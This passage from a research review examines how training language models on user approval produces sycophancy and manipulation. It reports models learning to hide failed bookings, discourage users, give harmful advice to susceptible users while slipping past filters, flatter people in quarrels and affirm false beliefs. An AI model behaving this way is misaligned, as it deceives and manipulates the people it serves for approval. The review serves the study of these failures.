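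In booking help, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. It might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini had information showing that the booking had failed and instructions that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through, and the model learned from them. In therapy talk, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

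Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes a correct answer when the user disagrees, and whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. Training on ratings often did not change scores on these tests or on a test for toxic language. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions contain no sign of a susceptible user. Checking conversations like those used in training worked better, at least for blatant harm, but only the developer can do that.

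*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model that ranks as more manipulative than others on one task may not do so on another, which is another reason to distrust any single test. However, the paper predicts no substantial near-term harm from the behaviour it measured, because the highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation.

Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying, with a prompt that pressed it to keep questioning its motives. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A developer who skimmed these reasons could be reassured, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

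### When a chatbot changes what people want

Some people give high ratings to replies that are bad for them. A chatbot can also change what people really want, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, so finding out what they want may not solve the problem.

They imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her, and she keeps eating badly. In the end she is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

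To make the difficulty precise, let $\theta_t$ stand for the person's state of mind at step $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let $R_\theta(a)$ be the value that someone in state $\theta$ gives to the system's action $a$. (This leaves out the surrounding circumstances, which the full version includes.) A developer has to choose whose values count:

$$
U_{\text{moment}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad
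U_{\text{end}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t), \qquad
U_{\text{start}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t)
$$

where $\theta_0$ is the person's state of mind at the start and $\theta_H$ their state of mind at the end.

Carroll and colleagues compare ways of scoring a system that can change its user's values. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer, which seeing one would make him. If the score uses Bob's values at each moment, the first theory scores −100, because he is still a sceptic when he sees it, and each later one scores +100. The total is positive from the third theory onwards, so a system that plans that far ahead will convert him. If the score uses his values at the end, converting him gives a positive total even after a single step, because as a believer he approves of having been shown what converted him. If the score uses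 his values at the start, the system doesn't convert him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back in if he began to have doubts.

Planning over a shorter period can remove the incentive for slow manipulation, but it is not a reliable fix because it also leaves out long-term harms. For example, it would count the clicks that clickbait gets but miss the later loss of readers' trust.

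Forbidding the system to influence people would rule out products that are sometimes meant to change them, such as tutoring and therapy. If Bob disliked jazz and came to love it, the numbers could be the same, but few people would object. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that the system may act only in ways Bob would prefer to having no system, whatever state of mind he might come to have. This rule is safe, but it often prevents the system from doing anything. They conclude that all eight objectives they examined either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

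OpenAI's promise, after the April update, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction has this weakness. If a companion app slowly teaches a lonely person to prefer it to other people, that person may report being very satisfied a year later. The developer has to decide whether to count that answer, and can't settle the question by collecting more data on satisfaction.

### Asking for feedback in hindsight

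Some harmful replies would be easy to catch if people gave their ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who rate advice immediately are rating a prediction of how it will turn out, which the AI can influence by being too optimistic. *RLHS* proposes showing raters what happens next before asking for a rating.

A language model simulates the outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people come to harm to collect training data would be unethical. The simulation must not depend on what the assistant said. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer's hopes may rise, but the simulated television that arrives is the same. The assistant therefore gains nothing by distorting the facts, although the simulation may contain mistakes.

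Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, with a larger Llama model playing the customers. When the simulated customers gave ratings immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. They then tested two versions of a shopping assistant on 200 real people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features were hidden. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

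| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| In hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned the outcome. On average, those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing.

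This is a strong result for advice that events can prove right or wrong. Hindsight would probably have helped the sleepless man as well, because by the next afternoon he would know what harm the long conversation had done. But the method deals with false beliefs about outcomes and assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. The shopping study guaranteed this by telling participants what to want. If a conversation has changed people's values, asking them afterwards is close to using $U_{\text{end}}$ from the earlier formulas, so a converted Bob would still give the conspiracy theories the top rating.

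Companionship also has no clear later outcome, like the arrival of a purchased television, by which to judge a conversation. To collect hindsight ratings for a companion app, a developer would have to simulate how a lonely person's friendships would develop over months, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect are hard to simulate. On a general test, sycophancy fell only slightly with hindsight feedback, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667, and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback. Hindsight feedback is a good remedy for overselling, but nobody has shown that it prevents emotional dependence.

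### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so critics could object that the model only learned to fool another model. They answer that few real people would have to behave this way for the result to matter. If 2 percent is enough, critics would have to claim that hardly anyone gives a thumbs-up to encouragement they will regret. This is a good reply to the claim that the result is irrelevant, but it doesn't establish that the 2 percent exist. The next section looks at how real people rate harmful conversations.

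Simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people doing airline and retail customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave higher ratings than people did. When the assistant made a mistake, the simulators tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. Higher ratings alone wouldn't have affected the manipulation experiment much, because training used only the top and bottom sixteenths, and adding a point to every rating wouldn't change which ones those were. The lack of pushback matters more, because a real customer might ask for a booking reference and expose the lie.

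In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to compare four chatbots and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the chatbots correctly overall, but they predicted individuals' preferences poorly and were much more alike than the real users. Simulation therefore seems least reliable at capturing differences between individuals, which targeting depends on.

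The same study supports part of the original finding. Two of its chatbots were trained on ratings that real people had given two years earlier. Participants preferred these two, which were also more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Tailoring a model to each person's own ratings added little beyond training on everyone's ratings together. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of models targeting particular users, although the study did not test for a small susceptible group.

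Tactics that a model learned elsewhere can also deceive real people. The shopping assistant had trained only on simulated customers, yet it misled human participants, who rated it highly until they learned the outcome. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found, in a study with 150 hours of work by human evaluators, that ordinary training on feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The objection is therefore weak against the lies about bookings, since real users can't see a failed booking either. It is stronger against therapy talk, because nobody has shown that real ratings would teach a model to pick out vulnerable people and encourage them to harm themselves.

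The experiment seems to have no published replication, with either real or simulated users. The closest follow-up is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This supports the general point that training for approval can reward deception, but it shares the weakness of relying on simulated people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines that weakness directly by studying how the choice of simulator affects the assistant that trains on it.

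Testing the therapy setting on real people would be unethical, but a shopping version would be fairly safe. Researchers could train an assistant on ratings from real customers, including a few who never check product details, and see whether it learns to misdescribe products only to those few. They could refund all the customers at the end.

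## What people approve of and what serves them

The simulated users in the manipulation experiment rewarded harmful replies because researchers had instructed them to. Two studies published in 2026 involved real people. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave people flattering or critical advice about a quarrel, and Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that it was distorting users' judgement. Both studies concern text chat.

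### How often chatbots take the user's side

Older tests of sycophancy check whether a model will agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user wrote, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

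In the study, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe their disputes and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers had lost the vote. A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or was planning to do.

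The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This figure seems to come from the general advice questions, for which the detailed results give 48 percent. It could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, so the models did so about 58 percent of the time under the first reading and about 88 percent under the second. The second seems likelier because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, so the gap is probably larger than "49 percent more often" implies.

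On the harmful statements, the models endorsed the action in 47 percent of the replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side in about 1,400 of 6,560 replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful action in ten, rejected slightly more, and gave no clear verdict on the rest.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time, against 0 percent for humans. The human figure is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts where voters had sided against the writer. A model choosing sides at random would have scored about 50 percent, so telling flattery from poor judgement also requires knowing how often a model condemns writers whom voters cleared. The gap on ordinary advice questions makes flattery the better explanation, since careless judgement alone would not consistently favour the person asking.

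### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In each dispute, voters had condemned the writer, while GPT‑4o had sided with the writer. Participants, who didn't know about the vote, read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters, and then wrote a message to the other person. They also rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

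In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved of them. These are the effects of the flattering version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
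|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +62% (2.04 points) | −28% (1.45 points) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +43% (1.53 points) | −21% (1.03 points) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% (1.04 points) | −10% (0.49 points) |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, probably because people already have firm opinions about their own quarrels. Even so, after eight turns, participants' average rating of how much they were in the right rose from about 4.2 to about 5.2. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

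People nevertheless rated the flattering responses about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chat and the first of the imagined disputes, they also trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions.

All of these figures compare flattery with disapproval. Without a neutral version, one can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people self-righteous and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a later experiment, with 1,099 people, that included one. After a single conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral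 one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The results don't conflict with the earlier ones, because blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from feeling in the right. But they suggest that some of the original gap came from the criticism.

Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants were presumably right, and a model that persuaded them to apologise did not serve them. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot's approval or disapproval can change how people see a quarrel, but not that the approval was misplaced in each case.

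### Tone, labels and warnings

The first experiment with imagined disputes also varied the tone of the reply, which was either warm, informal and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Whether the reply took people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone made no significant difference to either.

This is fairly encouraging for empathic voice interfaces, because it suggests that a system can sound kind without making people self-righteous. But the warmth was in the wording, and a warm voice may have a different effect. Cheng and colleagues also set the reply's advice and tone separately. Training a model to be warmer may change both, as a later section on the accuracy of such models explains.

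In the second experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In fact, AI systems wrote all the replies. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated its advice as worse, but the flattery influenced them just as much. The Decoder concluded that attempts to counteract the effect had "failed entirely". That goes too far, because the experiments tried only changing the tone and stating the source.

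A direct warning has since done little better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to an AI about real conflicts. A label identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A label warning that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong made people trust it less and consider it less objective, but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Regulators have shown interest in such labels, but this evidence suggests that a company could comply with a labelling rule and leave users about as exposed to the chatbot's influence as before.

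When flattery is heavy enough, people notice it and often dislike it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated five levels of reply to personal and workplace conflicts, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings were highest for the neutral or affirmative replies and lower for the critical and sycophantic ones. Perceived warmth followed the same pattern in most conditions, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most sycophantic replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, a part of sycophancy that people tend to like, from obsequiousness, a part that they don't.

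So training on approval would favour whatever level of agreement people like best, rather than ever more flattery. People probably like agreement best when they don't recognise it as flattery, and that would be harder to spot than the flattery of the April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### More agreeable than whom?

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, endorsed the finding that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements and behaviour. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a more cautious letter published in July, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agrees that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy. But Meng questions the comparison with humans, because highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect everyday conversation, in which people also flatter each other. Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy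 could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful, according to extracts in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026).

Cheng and colleagues concede part of this in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement, so no single group of humans is the right comparison. They compared the AI with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often regard AI as neutral. The result held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit voters. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than these strangers did.

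Meng has a good objection to the claim that chatbots are more agreeable than people, since a best friend who hears about the quarrel may well take the user's side as often as GPT‑4o does. But the experiments compared two AI replies, so their results don't depend on how agreeable humans are.

People know their friends are loyal and can allow for it, but participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the more objective participants thought their adviser was, the more its flattery affected them. The same amount of agreement may therefore do more harm coming from a chatbot than from a friend.

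The Reddit verdict is also limited as a moral standard because voters hear only one side of the story, and those who enjoy judging strangers online may be harsher than most people. The majority view of a different group of strangers would not necessarily be a better standard. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly measured sycophancy without asking people whether they perceive it. Asking would help establish what counts as flattery, though people who have just been flattered are poor judges of whether they deserved the praise.

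### What happened in real Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study of real conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone believes or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to disempowerment.

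The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025. AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and kept about 7 percent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" and looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as an expression of regret.

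| What Claude might distort | Typical severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives and agencies are stalking them | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes a user's romantic messages and says when to send them | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

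(Signs of distorted actions are more common than severe potential because the search for them included moderate cases.)

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues note that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent for software development. The rate rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude and reliance on it.

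Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude might distort beliefs, and outright invention was rare. Usually, a user suggested something, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on the confirmation. Anthropic stresses that users took an active part, asking questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and usually accepting the answers, rather than being passively manipulated. It concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

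The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's ratings against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The two matched exactly about 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. That is good for such a subjective task, but small errors matter when severe cases are rare. Moderate potential to distort beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. If Opus had misread one in ten of those as severe, the mistakes would account for about half of all the severe cases. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it published its rating instructions so that other companies can repeat the analysis.

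The two studies also disagree about what serves a user. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding. The *Science* study would count telling her she did the right thing as flattery, and telling her she owes her sister an apology as the better reply. Sharma and colleagues worry about both replies, because in either case Claude makes a moral judgement that is hers to make. They would prefer Claude to help her work out what she values.

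People often ask for advice because they want someone else's judgment, and answering with more questions can be evasive. But a chatbot that gives confident verdicts to millions of people after hearing only one side will often be wrong. Until researchers agree on which reply is best, they can show that what people approve of differs from one particular idea of their interests, but not that it differs from every reasonable idea of them.

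### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the potential distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so differences in how generously people rate conversations about, for example, relationships and code don't fully explain it.

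The distortion may not be why users liked the conversations. Someone in distress may be grateful for any attentive reply and might have rated a wiser one just as highly. Nobody knows, because each user saw only one version of the conversation. The *Science* experiments partly address this, since researchers randomly assigned people to flattery or criticism and found that flattery itself raised the ratings.

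The result changed once users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or distorted value judgements received fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some of these users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The reversal is partly a product of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs Opus screened for, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The reversal is especially uncertain for value judgements, since Sharma and colleagues had found no confirmed case to check that rating against.

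Beliefs were the exception, because people who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Most of them expressed continued belief and no regret, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships. This is the clearest case in either study of people approving of something that was against their interests. It depends much less on a theory of authentic values, since a man who cuts off his family over an imaginary conspiracy is worse off on almost any view.

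Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated sample during the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. This decline is compatible with the rise if people were bringing Claude more of the questions on which flattery does harm.

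### Does training on approval reward the harm?

Cheng and colleagues infer that developers who optimise for users' immediate satisfaction have probably already pushed their models towards appeasement, and that market forces are unlikely to correct this. Their study compares finished models with humans, so it doesn't test whether optimising for satisfaction made the models more appeasing. A test would compare the same model before and after training on approval. Meta's experiment with hearts, described in an earlier section, comes closer to that.

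The preference for flattery was modest. In the live chat, people rated the flattering version 0.46 points higher than the critical one on the seven-point quality scale. The reported uncertainty implies that individual ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points around the average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the flattered group would give a higher rating than a random person from the criticised group about 59 percent of the time.

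But optimisation can turn a small lead into a large change. In the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, a 59 percent chance of winning corresponds to a lead in reward of

$$\ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 0.36$$

The model in the earlier example flatters people 10 percent of the time before training. This lead raises that share to about 19 percent with the stronger penalty for drifting, $\beta = 0.5$, and to about 81 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. This is a rough illustration that treats approval as the only reward, but it shows that training can make flattery common even if people don't like it very much.

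In practice, models are rarely rewarded for approval alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give a disempowering answer, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-N selection, which picks the reply the preference model scores highest. Choosing from more drafts barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

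The preference model left the rate of disempowering replies roughly unchanged. That is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, since those alone seemed to favour disempowering conversations, but a model that always avoided such replies would have lowered the rate. If half of all drafts were disempowering, that model would select one only when every draft was, which happens about 6 percent of the time with four drafts and almost never with 32. The test can't settle the matter, because it used artificial prompts and a grader that sometimes classified near-identical replies differently. But it suggests that a reward that includes other aims can offset a preference for disempowering replies without discouraging them.

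The harm is also less certain than the preference. Apart from their messages, participants in the *Science* experiments reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised to the person they had quarrelled with. Someone who feels vindicated at first may still try to make up later.

Each participant also had only one conversation. Over time, people might learn to discount a chatbot that always agrees with them, or come to expect the same agreement from everyone else. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* offers some support for the second possibility. People who used a sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, by about 0.2 points, but spent no less time with others. When offered a choice of sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one. Later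 sections describe trials that lasted for weeks, including one with voice.

Asking for ratings in hindsight, as the shopping study in the previous section did, should work for people who sent messages Claude wrote and later regretted it. It would not work for people who left with a false belief and kept it, because they would probably give the conversation a thumbs-up again.

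## Training a model to sound warmer

In the quarrel experiments, a warm style did not by itself change people's judgements, but training a model to sound warmer can also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to sound warmer and found that the retrained models made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with false beliefs. The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, used only text. Researchers have tested speech models for sycophancy much less than text models.

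### How the models became warmer

The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT‑4o rewrite each of the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions, which call for empathy, reassurance, an informal style and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT‑4o to imitate the rewritten replies.

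To measure warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how much likelier a reply $y$ is to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". In simplified form, the score is

$$W(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{"My friend said"}) - \log P(y \mid \text{"The stranger said"})$$

Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

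Retraining can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers also retrained three of the models (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT‑4o) on cold replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. According to the earlier version, GPT‑4o made these by removing the warmth from the warm replies. If the warm rewriting had introduced mistakes into the training data, many would presumably have carried over into the cold replies. But the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the originals' to only 3 points above. In 79 percent of the test conditions, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models.

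The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They did about as well on standard tests of maths and general knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only these tests would have found little wrong.

### More errors, especially with sad users

The models answered questions in their own words, and GPT‑4o graded the answers. Retraining for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is large given that the models' original error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent.

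In their summary, Ibrahim and colleagues give an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks. It may describe the worst combinations of model and question. The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase and therefore much smaller. The average of 7.4 points is the safer figure to quote.

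The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question, for example to express an emotion or a false belief. These are the warm models' extra errors compared with the originals:

| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
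| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the analysis behind the last two rows, the gap was 6.8 points when the user added nothing, so a stated false belief accounts for about 4 of the 11 points. Sadness added about 4.5 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were especially unreliable with sad users, who are presumably among the people warmth is meant to help.

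In one example, a user asks whether Hitler escaped from Berlin to Argentina in 1945 and adds that they think he did. The original model answers no, and that he and Eva Braun killed themselves in his bunker on 30 April. The warm model's answer begins, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together." It continues that many people believe he escaped and that there is no definitive proof, but claims that several declassified American documents support the idea.

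The retraining made friendly openings more likely, though it was not meant to teach the model anything new about Hitler. A language model generates each word to fit the words before it, so a flat "no" would be an odd continuation of an opening that treats the escape as an intriguing possibility. This plausibly explains the mistake, but the researchers did not test it.

Another user asks whether the moon landings were real. The warm model answers that people have many different opinions about them. The user hasn't suggested that the landings were faked, but the answer still avoids contradicting people outside the conversation who believe they were.

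### Why warmth might bring agreement

One explanation that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that warmth and agreement occur together in what people write. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to stay on good terms, and models learn from their text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned to agree with a doubtful claim 80 percent of the time when it is being warm and 50 percent of the time otherwise. If training raises the share of warm replies from 20 to 90 percent, the overall rate of agreement changes from

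$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 56\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 77\%$$

although nobody has rewarded agreement. This would explain how replies rewritten to keep the same facts could still make a model less truthful.

The other explanation is that raters may prefer a warm wrong answer to a cool correct one. Preference training would then teach a model to put harmony ahead of accuracy, and retraining it for warmth would strengthen that tendency.

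Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, provide some evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

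The earlier stage, in which the models learned from examples, increased one kind of sycophancy and reduced another. On a test of social sycophancy, the models became 27 to 35 points more likely to validate people and accept their assumptions. But they became 8 to 18 points less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected.

These results make it more plausible that imitation alone could produce the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Human preferences may still contribute, because developers often take example answers from existing models, which may have learned to please people through preference training. Yang and colleagues also studied training on fixed sets of compared replies, so their result may not apply to training on live users' thumbs-ups, as OpenAI has done.

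### Can a model be warm and accurate?

A reply can be both warm and accurate. *FIGS* (2026) contains 50 pairs of replies that share the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reaches the conclusion that the facts support, and the other agrees with the user without checking. *FIGS* also gives examples of warm replies that an older test wrongly counts as sycophantic. It is harder to establish whether training can make a model write warm, accurate replies consistently.

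Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that retraining causes the damage blamed on warmth. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies often did as much harm as training on the warm ones. Llama's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 9 points with either version, and DeepSeek's on trivia fell by 14 points with the original replies but 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

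This is a good reason to doubt warmth experiments on small models, but the objection is much weaker for larger ones, because retraining in a cold style did little harm to models with 32 billion parameters or more in the *Nature* study. Both results could be right, because the two studies tested different things. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about medicine and common misconceptions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models write their own answers, which leaves room for a response that opinions differ.

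Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, which they call adaptive, replies were direct for maths, firm when the user might want false agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Both versions mostly preserved factual accuracy. But the always-warm version lowered honesty by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The adaptive models were more honest than the warm ones in all three cases, and also when trained on the larger set of conversations. This suggests that indiscriminate warmth itself reduces honesty.

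However, the adaptive models were not much warmer than the originals. Llama's score for empathy on mental-health questions rose only from 3.47 to 3.57 and Qwen's fell, whereas warm rewrites of the larger set had raised Llama's to 4.28. It is easier to keep a model accurate if it barely becomes warmer. Sycophancy also remained very high. Llama sided with the user on matters of opinion about 96 percent of the time before the adaptive training and 90 percent afterwards.

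Instructions can help without retraining. Telling GPT‑4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia accuracy from 73 to 62 percent, but telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. Many real messages mix feelings and facts, such as a frightened question about a symptom. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to factual questions, honesty improved in all six models they tested, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

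So the trade-off is not inevitable, and matching the tone to the question seems to reduce it. But none of these experiments produced a model that was both much warmer in every kind of conversation and just as accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

### Do speech models give in more easily?

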